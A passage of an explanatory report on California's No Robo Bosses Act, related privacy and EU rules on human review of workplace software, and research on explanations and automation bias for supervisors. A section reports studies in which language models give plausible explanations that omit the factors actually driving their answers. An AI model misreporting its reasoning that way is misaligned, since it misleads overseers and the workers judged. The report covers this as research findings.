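California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, is the law that best fits the warehouse supervisor's situation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the output assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). This definition very likely includes a warehouse score.

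The act's main duties concern discipline and dismissal, and they depend on how heavily the employer relies on the software:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on the software.
- If it relies *primarily* on the software's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. It must also notify the worker in writing and, on request, describe the worker's own data that the software used.
- If the output plays a smaller part, neither the corroboration nor the notice is required.

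The act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". If the software proposes a warning and the supervisor approves it unread, the employer has relied solely on the software in any ordinary sense. If the supervisor instead talks to the worker, checks the error records and decides that the problem is carelessness rather than speed, the score merely drew attention to the case and would be hard to call the primary basis for the decision. A supervisor who reads the score, glances at the worker's file, finds nothing surprising and approves the warning falls between these cases, and a court could reasonably rule either way.

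The uncertainty is a risk for employers, because the act puts the burden of proof on them. Once someone has shown that an employer used such software to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it met the act's requirements. But an employer must give notice only if it primarily relied on the software, and the employer is the first to judge whether it did. If it wrongly decides that the score was secondary, the worker may never learn of the score and so may not know to complain.

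Corroboration is a weaker requirement than the one in earlier versions of the bill. The April version required an "independent investigation" whenever an output assisted a decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. By June, according to a later analysis, the employer had to investigate only if it primarily relied on the output. The enacted text no longer mentions an investigation. It allows the reviewer to use data that the system collected or used to produce its output, *or* other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations and interviews with witnesses.

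The word "or" makes a large difference to the worker who trained a colleague. Her supervisor could corroborate the warning by opening the scan log, counting the tasks, and confirming that they produce the low score, but the log would never show the hours she spent training. A supervisor who had to investigate and gather separate evidence would probably have talked to her.

Checking the system's own data can be useful because the log might show that a scanner was offline or that the system had credited one worker's scans to another, and a small employer may have no peer reviews or witnesses to consult. The act also bars the employer from using an output that the reviewer finds "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". A supervisor who already knows about the training can therefore call the score incomplete and stop the warning. However, the act doesn't require the reviewer to look for such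 facts, and it sets no standard for the reviewer's training or authority.

Summaries of the act can mislead about when its duties apply. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, a press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes verification as required when employers use software to "assist" in discipline, but the enacted duty applies only when they primarily rely on the software. The California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)* refers to "employment-related decisions" in general, although the duties to corroborate and give notice cover only discipline and dismissal.

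California's privacy agency defines human involvement more strictly. Its rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act. A reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. If the training hours were relevant, the supervisor in the training case couldn't meet this test by looking only at the scan log.

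But the definition determines whether the privacy rules apply. If the reviewer meets it, the software doesn't count as automated decision-making technology. If not, the employer must give the worker notice, access to information and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out. SB 947 expressly leaves those rules in force, so an employer can corroborate a warning well enough for SB 947 and still be subject to them.

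The following table compares what each law expects of the person.

| | Decisions covered | Must know | Must do | Must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22A (ICO draft) | Significant decisions about a person | The system's logic, limits and risks | Review each decision before it takes effect, using the data behind it | The result |
| GDPR, Article 22 (2018 guidelines) | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Enough to judge the case competently | Consider all the relevant data | The result |
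| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, including evaluating workers | The system's capacities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Oversee the system, with no fixed review of each case | The output, including by stopping the system |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Decisions by labour platforms | Enough to oversee the system | Take any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account | Automated decisions, with protection from reprisals |
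| SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal, where the employer primarily relies on software | Not specified | Corroborate the decision, possibly from the system's own data | No authority specified, but a finding that the output is wrong bars its use |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions, including discipline and work allocation | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The decision |

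### Why most rosters escape

These laws give little help to the shop manager who is short of staff on Saturday afternoon. The UK and EU data protection rules require a significant effect on a particular person, which one busy shift will rarely have. Her program also builds the roster mostly from forecasts, availability and a budget, so it may involve little evaluation of anyone. The rules could apply if the software cut one worker's hours week after week because it predicted that the worker would be slow. The ICO lists financial and employment circumstances among the effects to consider, and its example of pay set shift by shift is close to hours set week by week.

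The AI Act makes a similar distinction. A program that gives the best shifts to the best sellers allocates work according to individual behaviour, so it probably counts as high-risk. One that matches available staff to expected customer numbers probably doesn't, although an employer should check whether its "availability" setting also ranks people by reliability. The Platform Work Directive covers decisions about working time, but it doesn't apply to shops, because they are not platforms.

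The review and notice duties California enacted in SB 947 do not cover work schedules or performance evaluations, although a California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill included "work schedule" and "performance evaluation" in its definitions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also named schedule-setting among the growing uses of such software. SB 947 still bars employers from using the software to break labour law, so a roster that denied people their legal rest breaks would violate both SB 947 and the law on breaks.

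The privacy agency's rules cover scheduling, which National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* lists alongside hiring, promotion and dismissal. But the employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the software only to allocate work, the software works for that purpose, and it doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Workers would still be entitled to notice and an explanation. If the shop manager properly reviews each roster and can change it, the employer doesn't have to provide those either.

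This pattern makes sense, because losing a job usually does more harm than an awkward shift. But it means the law covers scheduling least, though scheduling is probably the more common use of the software. A worker on variable hours can lose substantial income through a series of small scheduling decisions, and a test that examines each one separately may never find a significant effect.

### Objections from employers and workers

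Employers' first objection is that these laws are too broad. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, a forerunner of SB 947, but Governor Newsom vetoed it (Crowell, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). He objected that its unfocused notice requirements would reach businesses using even innocuous tools. SB 947 is narrower, but a coalition that included hospital employers still opposed it. The law firm CDF Labor Law, in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), says the bill would add a significant new set of obligations to existing regulation. Compliance is harder for an employer operating in several jurisdictions, because one warning procedure may have to satisfy different legal tests with different records.

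The other objection is cost, which the ICO partly concedes. Employers buy recruitment software to reduce human labour, so a duty to have people review its output removes some of the benefit. The supervisor in the invented warehouse had only a fifth of the time needed for proper checks. The laws do allow cheaper options, such as full automation with safeguards in the UK and corroboration from existing data in California. If an employer can afford neither a proper check nor a fair appeal for a disciplinary decision, that is a better reason to use the tool less than to drop the review.

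Critics on the workers' side think California gave away too much. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) publishes successive official digests of the bill, which show that an early version would have let workers sue for damages themselves. Another version would have given them a copy of the last 12 months of their data, where the enacted text requires only a description. The last round of amendments also replaced "worker" with "employee" and took "deactivation" out of the main duties, though a stray reference to it remains in the clause on the burden of proof. The act contains no specific exemption for gig workers, although an article in the National Law Review describes one. Whether the act protects a driver will depend on whether the law treats her as an employee.

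The same article's main criticism is of enforcement. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, and the penalty is $500 per violation. Employees may sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which covers labour violations, but according to the article they can't recover lost wages or compensation for distress. For a large employer, $500 may be less than the cost of investigating a dismissal properly. Penalties for violations across many workers would add up, and a court can also order the employer to stop, but enforcement depends heavily on officials having the time and evidence to bring cases.

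An employer and a union can waive the entire act for workers covered by their contract if the contract does so explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and provides protection from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this to negotiate something better than corroboration, such as a guaranteed conversation before any warning. But the act doesn't specify how much protection the contract must provide, so workers with a weak union could end up with less.

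Large penalties don't solve the problem of delay. The fine against Uber came four years after the last of the events it covers, and the appeal could take years more. The fine also doesn't compensate the drivers. Reuters reported that PersonalData.io, the Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation.

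## Showing the manager how a schedule or score was produced

Under several of these laws, a reviewer is expected to understand the software's output, and whether she can depends largely on what her screen shows. To find an error, a manager has to see which data the software used, how old they are, which data were missing, how uncertain the forecast is, which weights and limits the employer set, and what change would have produced a different result. An invented roster and an invented score show what she can miss without this information.

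### A roster that is one worker short

The scheduling program forecasts 96 customers between two and three o'clock on Saturday afternoon. The employer assumes that one worker can serve 24 customers an hour, so the shop needs 96 ÷ 24 = 4 workers. But the labour budget covers only three workers for that hour, so the manager receives a roster with three names.

If the manager sees only the names on the roster, she will probably blame the forecast, because she knows about the street market and assumes the program doesn't. She enters the market as a local event, and the forecast rises to 120. The shop now needs five workers under the employer's formula, but the roster still has three because the budget hasn't changed. She could easily conclude that the program ignores her corrections and stop making them.

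A better screen would have shown her the steps behind the number from the start:

| | Saturday, 2 to 3 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Latest sales data | Last Sunday |
| Gaps in the data | Till offline on one Saturday afternoon, recorded as no customers |
| Local events entered | None |
| Forecast | 96 customers, probably between 80 and 115 |
| Customers per worker | 24 (set by head office) |
| Workers needed | 4 |
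| Workers rostered | 3 |
| Reason for the difference | Labour budget |
| Change that would add a worker | A higher budget for this hour |

The reason for the difference matters most here, because she can see from it that she should go straight to head office. The top rows still help her check the forecast. For example, they mark the broken till's zeros as missing data.

The range shows how much the "4" could change. With 80 customers the shop would still need four workers (80 ÷ 24 is 3.3, which rounds up), and with 115 it would need five. Three would be enough only for 72 customers or fewer, so ordinary uncertainty about demand can't justify this roster. However, programs often estimate such ranges from their past errors, and those ranges don't account for a market that nobody has entered into the program.

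The suggested change in the last row is harder to get right than it looks. If the minimum shift is four hours, adding a fourth worker at two o'clock costs four hours of wages rather than one. The program has to check the change against all the other rules before showing it, or the manager will ask head office for the wrong thing.

### A score two points below the threshold

The warehouse supervisor's software calculates a score from three measures, each out of 100:

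score = 0.5 × speed + 0.3 × attendance + 0.2 × customer rating

An evaluation program might weight speed at 50%, attendance at 30% and customer rating at 20%, and propose a warning for anyone who scores below 75. One worker has 60 for speed, 90 for attendance and 80 for customer rating, which gives 30 + 27 + 16 = 73. But for part of the week, a faulty scanner failed to record some of her work. Without the fault, her speed would have been 70 and her score 35 + 27 + 16 = 78, so the program would not have proposed a warning.

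The arithmetic is correct both times, so a supervisor who only checks the sum will find nothing wrong. He needs to be able to open the speed figure and see which hours and which scanner it came from. He might then notice that the worker's rate dropped suddenly on Wednesday morning and recovered when she changed scanners. He could ask her about the drop even if nobody had logged the scanner fault.

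Knowing that a speed of 64 would have been enough, because 32 + 27 + 16 = 75, also helps the manager. He can then ask whether a bad scanner could account for four points, which is much easier to judge than whether the score is "fair".

### What each method can reveal

The score in this example is a directly readable rule, because the supervisor can recalculate it himself. This transparency is a strong reason to prefer simple formulas for decisions about discipline. But he can't necessarily check the inputs, as the scanner example shows, and the formula doesn't explain why speed counts for half. The screen could at least show who chose the weights and when, so that he knows whom to ask.

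Other models, such as those that combine hundreds of small decision trees, are too complex to read, so developers apply a separate method to the finished model to explain its results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes the most common types of explanation that explainable AI (XAI) uses to support decisions. Two of them, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, are directly relevant to the supervisor's problem.

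A feature attribution divides a result among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, does this by averaging each input's effect over all possible combinations of inputs. For a weighted sum like the warehouse score, treating the inputs as independent, it reduces to a short formula:

contribution = weight × (this worker's value − the average value in the comparison group)

If the team averages 72 for speed, 88 for attendance and 80 for customer rating, its average score is 78.4. The worker's speed changes her score by 0.5 × (60 − 72) = −6 points relative to that average, her attendance adds 0.6 and her rating makes no difference, so she scores 73. The supervisor can see that speed accounts for the gap, so he knows what to check.

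The manager doesn't learn why the speed is low, because slow work and a broken scanner both enter the formula as 60 and produce the same −6. The figure also depends on the comparison group. Against a night shift that averages 58, a speed of 60 would contribute +1, so the screen has to name the group. An attribution can only cover the model's inputs. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) names mentoring among the kinds of work that are hard to measure and so drop out of algorithmic evaluations. Mentoring would therefore not appear in the list at all, even with a zero beside it.

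A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. For this worker, it could be a speed of 64, a customer rating of 90, or attendance of about 97. All three are correct under the formula, but they aren't evidence of what happened that week. The designer also decides which of them to display, and a supervisor who sees only "raise speed to 64" may take it as advice for the worker when the recorded speed is wrong.

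Anchor explanations, which Haag describes, are also useful because they identify changes that would leave the result the same. In the shop, any forecast of 49 customers or more would have produced a roster of three, because the budget rules out a fourth worker even when the forecast is above 72. If the manager had seen this, she would have known that correcting the forecast upwards wouldn't get her another worker.

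### Finding the limits behind a schedule

A whole roster is harder to explain than a single score because each assignment depends on the others. One worker may have Saturday off because a colleague has reached her maximum hours and another is on leave. The manager needs to know which constraints shaped the roster, and a list of the limits it reached doesn't show this. A roster may use the whole budget and still be the one the program would have chosen with more money. To find out whether a limit affected the roster, the program has to relax that limit and solve again.

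The water department in Suita, Japan, has used a system of this kind since May 2026 (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026, *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation*). It draws up rosters for 14 people. Six must be at work every day (or at least six on ordinary weekdays), two of them at a branch office, and at least one must be a section chief or higher. If the program finds no roster that meets all the rules, it tries again, allowing people fewer weekly days off than they are due, at a very high penalty, while keeping the other rules fixed. A check sheet then lists the days off each person was due, the days they got, and any shortage.

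In a test, Kobayashi and colleagues moved the monthly staff meeting from the third Thursday to the third Monday. The program proved within four seconds that no roster could satisfy every rule. On its second attempt, it produced a roster that gave five people one day off instead of two in a September week with three public holidays. Someone reading the check sheet can see who loses a day off and when, and decide whether the meeting is worth it. Another sheet lists meetings that the program moved because they fell on a non-business day. The program makes these changes before it starts solving, so a manager could not identify them from the finished roster alone.

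The sheets have gaps, though. The second attempt relaxes only days off, so the problem always appears as a shortage of days off, and the program never tests whether five people on one of those days would have solved it. The program also makes the second attempt when the first runs out of time, which doesn't prove that the rules conflict. Before she drops any rules, a manager needs to know whether the first attempt found a conflict or ran out of time. The program also reads a file of requested days off but doesn't use it, so someone who entered a request could wrongly assume that the roster took it into account.

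Rosters also depend on weights. The Suita program adds a penalty of 400,000 for each day of excess inequality in public-holiday leave, but only 1 for each missing second manager. The developers set these weights in consultation with the staff member who prepares the rosters. A manager who could not see them and wondered why only one senior person was working on Sunday might look for a staff shortage, when the cause was the low penalty.

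The same staff member estimates that a monthly roster now takes two to three hours to prepare instead of 12 to 18. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't measure the time formally, and they didn't test whether the check sheets help anyone find errors.

Some scheduling rules were never written by a person, so the manager has no one to ask about them. *A study on constraint extraction and exception exclusion in care worker scheduling* (2025) presents a method that extracts constraints from past rosters. If a care home never gave someone Sunday shifts because she had small children, such a program might keep her Sundays free after the children had grown up. A report that listed "no Sundays" as a constraint would be accurate, but the manager would also need to know that it came from an old pattern rather than from a contract or the law.

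A manager may also want to ask what would happen if she made a particular change. Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, built a tool for this with Terranova, a company that makes software for utilities. The tool treats each assignment of a job to a worker as an argument and records which arguments conflict. Each kind of conflict has its own explanation. The schedule is impossible if two workers have the same job, and inefficient if swapping two jobs would shorten the longest workload.

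Leigh and colleagues had 28 Terranova employees repair faulty schedules, half of them by hand and half with the tool. Participants gave correct answers 54% of the time by hand and 74% with the tool, and their median time per question fell from 368 to 71 seconds. But the tool also suggested improvements, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed. The researchers used the tool's own checks to decide which schedules were correct. Those checks mainly cover moving one job or swapping two, so a schedule can pass them even if a larger rearrangement would be better.

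The exceptions included a question on which the tool recommended a schedule that was not the best available, and every participant gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standards. On another question, the solution was to move a piece of equipment to a different worker first, but the tool looped over moving the job, and only 29% of participants found the correct schedule. Explaining what is wrong with a schedule helps less when the tool's search is too narrow to find the remedy.

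### A record of the calculation and a story about it

A vendor can also use a language model, a program that generates text, to put a result into sentences. For the warehouse worker, the model might write that she "worked more slowly than her colleagues in the second half of the week and should focus on her pace". The scanner had failed, so this would be false, even though it sounds reasonable and fits the number.

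A record of the calculation is different. It stores the inputs as they were on the day, the version of the formula, the weights, the limits and the intermediate results. Anyone who runs it again should get 73. Nobody can recalculate the score from a paragraph about her pace. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the result, and plausible if readers find it convincing. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns that a language model can produce a convincing rationale without identifying where the decision came from. (LLM is short for large language model.)

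The risk is smaller, but remains, when the language model only puts another program's calculation into words. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the actual SHAP values behind unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. In the employment cases, a model predicted which Saudi employees would leave their jobs, and the researchers imagined an employer denying those employees promotion because of the prediction. The language models still made plausible but false statements.

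Certain values in a person's file triggered these statements. Those values are more common in some social groups than in others, so some groups received less accurate explanations. When the prompt also disclosed characteristics such as sex or age, the models gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Using a more faithful model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the characteristics mostly removed the differences in amount and tone. An employer should therefore check the explanations for bias separately, even if it has already tested the score.

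Software can do part of that check. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts the statements about each input from the text, including whether the input raised or lowered the result and how much it mattered. The system compares these statements with the original SHAP table and sends corrections back to the model that wrote the text. It could catch a statement that low speed had raised the worker's score, but a statement that she had lost motivation would be harder to catch because the table has no row for motivation.

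If a language model made the evaluation, there may be no formula to compare its explanation with. Researchers then have to change the input and see whether the answer changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models quiz questions with several possible answers and a short profile of each answer. The models were asked to name a fact missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. In about 32% of the cases where a model named a specific fact, the profile already contained it.

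Rastogi then added the fact that a model had cited as missing and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so the stated reason seemed to matter. A second group of three didn't show the same effect. The candidates were mostly films and people in a quiz rather than job applicants, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the 32% can't be used as an estimate for workplace software. Employers can still copy the method. If a system attributes a result to a missing training certificate, they can add the certificate and run the evaluation again.

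In a medical example in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a Claude model's explanations often left out the two factors that most affected its answers, the patient's living conditions and medical history, but always mentioned some that had little effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which models relied on hints in the question and often failed to mention them. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found that, on a task of matching database records, methods applied from outside the model produced consistently more faithful explanations than the model's own.

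The best evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which covers 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. People or programs can predict a model's behaviour more accurately with its explanations than without them. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer, so they evidently contain information about how the model tends to decide.

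These findings are compatible, because a supervisor could learn from a model's explanations which factors generally influence its output and still be misled about a particular worker. A disciplinary warning depends on the particular case, so the written explanation should link each claim to the entry in the record that supports it. If no such entry exists, the supervisor should treat the claim as a guess.

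### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Even a faithful explanation may not improve the manager's decision. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does, because accuracy also rises when managers accept more advice that is mostly right. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right. Without explanations, managers accept 80 of the right ones and reject five of the ten wrong ones, so they decide 85 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 88 of the right ones but reject only two of the wrong ones, so they decide 90 correctly. Their accuracy has improved, but they catch two errors instead of five.

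Bansal and colleagues (2021) found something similar in an early experiment, described in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They paid online workers to decide whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. Each condition had about 100 people. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and participants earned a bonus that they couldn't get by simply copying it.

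On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation, not a significant difference. Explaining the recommendation tended to help when the AI was right, but it made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions when the AI was wrong. Using highlights chosen by one of the researchers as the explanation did not significantly improve the results either.

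Bansal and colleagues also showed participants an argument for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed less with the AI's uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. This was probably in part because they still had to spot the errors the AI made with high confidence, and they saw no opposing argument for those.

Later research has mostly confirmed that explanations add little. In a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, Haag compared the share of decisions people got right. People given AI advice with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people given the advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If managers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding an explanation would raise it by about one point.

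Even that may be an overestimate, because the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations based on similar examples. The meta-analysis measures overall accuracy, so it can't show whether people rejected more wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) summarises studies that looked at correct and incorrect advice separately. In those studies, explanations made people follow advice more often without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect.

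*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined the review of court judgments against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and generally performed better than either the assistant alone or unaided reviewers. They still followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers had judged correctly. The study compared reviewers with and without the assistant, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

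These experiments are a good reason not to count an explanation as a safeguard, but they are weaker evidence against showing managers the data. Participants in Bansal's experiment could already read the full review, and the highlights only drew attention to some of its words. A supervisor who learns which scanner produced the scores gains a new fact that he can check against what he knows. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also reports a finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations could make people rely more on a language model's answers, whereas sources could help them reject wrong ones.

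A link to the scan log would therefore probably help more than a paragraph justifying the score. But none of these studies tested this with supervisors and disciplinary warnings, and someone still has to open the log. Prompts that make people think before they accept a recommendation address the second problem more directly.

### Secrecy, gaming and overload

Much of the information a manager needs to understand a score belongs to the employer, so showing it wouldn't reveal the trade secrets that vendors may want to protect. The employer set the labour budget, the threshold and often the weights, and it owns the scanner that failed. A vendor can also let a supervisor change an input and see the new result without handing over its code or explaining how it trained the model.

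That compromise works better for complex models than for simple ones. If the supervisor raises each input of the warehouse score by ten points in turn, the score rises by five, three and two, which reveals the weights. A vendor can't answer such questions accurately and keep a simple formula secret. Employers should settle whether the formula will be disclosed before buying, because a court's power to examine a trade secret later doesn't help a supervisor who has to decide about a warning today.

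The objection about gaming is that people who know the formula will work to it. If speed makes up half the score, workers may choose small items and stop helping colleagues. This can happen, but secrecy offers limited protection. The Amazon workers whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed already knew a lot about their target rates and how the system counted idle time. If people can raise a score without doing the job better, the measure is flawed whether or not they know the weights. The objection is stronger where software looks for theft or fraud, because a thief who knows the exact trigger can stay just below it. There, the employer could show the supervisor the evidence in a particular case without telling staff the general trigger.

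Managers can also game a score. A supervisor who sees that a speed of 64 avoids a warning knows how much to add to a friend's record. This is a reason to log every correction and the evidence for it rather than to hide the calculation, because hiding it would also stop honest supervisors from finding the scanner fault.

The most practical objection is overload, since a supervisor with two minutes for each warning won't read nine rows of data, let alone a scan log. The screen can show the main reason first, such as "4 needed, 3 rostered: labour budget", and keep the rest one click away. For scores, it can highlight anything unusual, such as missing hours, a device fault or a result close to the threshold. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when the form of the information suits the task. On that view, a timeline of scans would help a supervisor check for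 measurement errors more than a chart of contributions would.

Highlighting can mislead a supervisor, who will tend to assume that a warning with nothing highlighted is sound. If the system has no data on scanner faults, it will highlight nothing even when the scanner was faulty. The screen should therefore distinguish "no fault found" from "not checked", so that the supervisor knows when to ask the worker.

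## Getting managers to judge a recommendation before they accept it

A supervisor can approve a warning after reading only the score, even when the scan log is one click away. Whether he forms his own view depends partly on what the screen shows first and what he must do before approving. Designers can change both, but most changes make the review take longer, and a supervisor in a hurry can get around all of them.

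### How the layout steers the decision

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they saw early, an effect called anchoring. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants judged products after reading an AI summary and user reviews. Their judgements followed the direction of what they had read more closely when the summary came first (regression coefficients of 0.25 for attitude to the product and 0.22 for intention to buy it, both statistically significant). The order changed the summary's influence much more than that of the reviews, which was about the same in either position. Supervisors may not respond as shoppers do, but an employer can put the scan record above the score at almost no cost.

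Anchors also affect managers who rate their own staff. In *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser studied a multinational firm whose managers normally see each employee's self-rating before giving their own. In 2016 the firm ran out of time to share the self-ratings, and managers' ratings matched them less closely. But gaps by gender and race stayed the same because managers anchored on previous years' ratings instead. Hiding this week's score from the warehouse supervisor may therefore have little effect if last month's is still visible. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025), the firm had no objective measure of performance, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the ratings had become more accurate.

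Colour bands add a second distortion by making small differences look large. Suppose the warehouse screen shows scores below 75 in red, 75 to 84 in amber and the rest in green. Workers with 74 and 75 then look different, but workers with 75 and 84 look the same. In the earlier example, a faulty scanner alone lowered a score by five points, which is enough to move a worker from amber to red. Busy readers also use colours to decide where to look, as did the hiring manager in the ICO's report who barely glanced at her red candidates. An employer could reserve the strong colour for problems with the data and print the score in black.

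A sorted list directs attention in a similar way. If the software ranks 30 workers for the best shifts and the screen has room for ten, the manager may never see a worker who ranks 24th because of a faulty scanner. A list of proposed warnings that starts with the lowest scores leaves the borderline cases, where a small error matters most, until the end, when the supervisor is tired. Sorting by missing data or closeness to the threshold would put those cases first. An alphabetical list avoids favouring anyone by score, but it doesn't help the supervisor choose where to spend time.

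Bulk approval does the most damage, because an "approve all" button lets a supervisor send out 60 warnings, six of them undeserved, without opening one. Removing the button helps less than it seems to, since the supervisor can still click through all 60 in two minutes, at two seconds each. Approving a whole roster at once is normal, because a shop manager can't deliberate over each of 80 shifts. She needs the program to highlight the few places where a binding constraint changed the result or where staffing differs sharply from the previous week.

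### The first test of cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online participants. The participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

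Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they either decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the share of participants' answers that named the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
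|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. Forcing helped, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A quarter of the questions had a wrong suggestion, so the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the others from about 72% to 67%. That trade-off may be worthwhile for disciplinary warnings, because an undeserved warning harms a worker more than a missed one harms an employer.

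The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple wait. People also tended to trust and like the designs that helped them least against wrong suggestions. An employer who chose a screen by asking supervisors which one they preferred could therefore easily pick one that gives them less help against wrong recommendations. Forcing worked best for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among them, fully correct answers to the questions the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

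Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who dislike demanding mental work. Forcing can help, but an employer can't assume it will work for a particular task and group of supervisors.

### Recording a judgement before the score appears

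In the warehouse, a judgement-first screen could work like this:

1. The supervisor opens a case and sees the week's scans, absences and logged training, without the score or the proposed action.
2. He chooses "warning", "no warning" or "not enough information" and types a few words of explanation.
3. The score and the proposed warning appear.
4. He keeps or changes his answer, and the system stores both versions.

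If the list in the first step contains only workers whom the software has flagged, the supervisor knows the recommendation before he opens a case. To hide it, the employer would have to mix in workers with ordinary scores. At two minutes a case, the 60 flagged workers already fill the two hours that the supervisor in the earlier example had, and adding 20 workers with ordinary scores would take another 40 minutes.

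The shop manager can do the same thing with much less effort. Before opening Saturday's roster, she enters how many people she would want in each of the three busiest hours, which takes about a minute. If she entered five for two o'clock and the roster shows three, she will notice the difference. If she had seen the roster first, three might have seemed about right.

A recorded judgement doesn't free people from the machine's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw an AI's recommendation and assessed the case again. The researchers measured how far they moved:

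weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a supervisor would give a worker 80, sees a software score of 60 and settles on 70, the weight on the software's score is (70 − 80) ÷ (60 − 80) = 0.5. The experts' average weight was 0.51, or about halfway. Moving halfway can be sensible when both estimates contain useful information, so the average alone doesn't prove bias. But the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, which is harder to defend because a shorter deadline doesn't make the AI more accurate.

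People may also examine advice less critically when it agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. A supervisor who already considers a worker lazy will probably take a low score as proof. Recording his judgement before he sees the score can't correct that prejudice, and a score that matches it may make him more certain.

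A supervisor can defeat the design most easily by entering "warning" every time and waiting for the score. He can also look up the score on another screen first. Crude attempts show up in the stored answers, because his first answers will all be the same or will match the score suspiciously well. The stored answers also show when he changed his mind after seeing the software's answer. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if his first answer already agreed with the software's, no one can tell from the record whether he relied on it.

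Keeping such records can influence supervisors too. In the workplace experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), people chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. They relied on the AI less when a personnel evaluator could see that they did. A supervisor who thinks changing his answer looks weak may stick to a bad first judgement, so the employer should make clear that he is free to revise it.

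### Making the supervisor use the evidence

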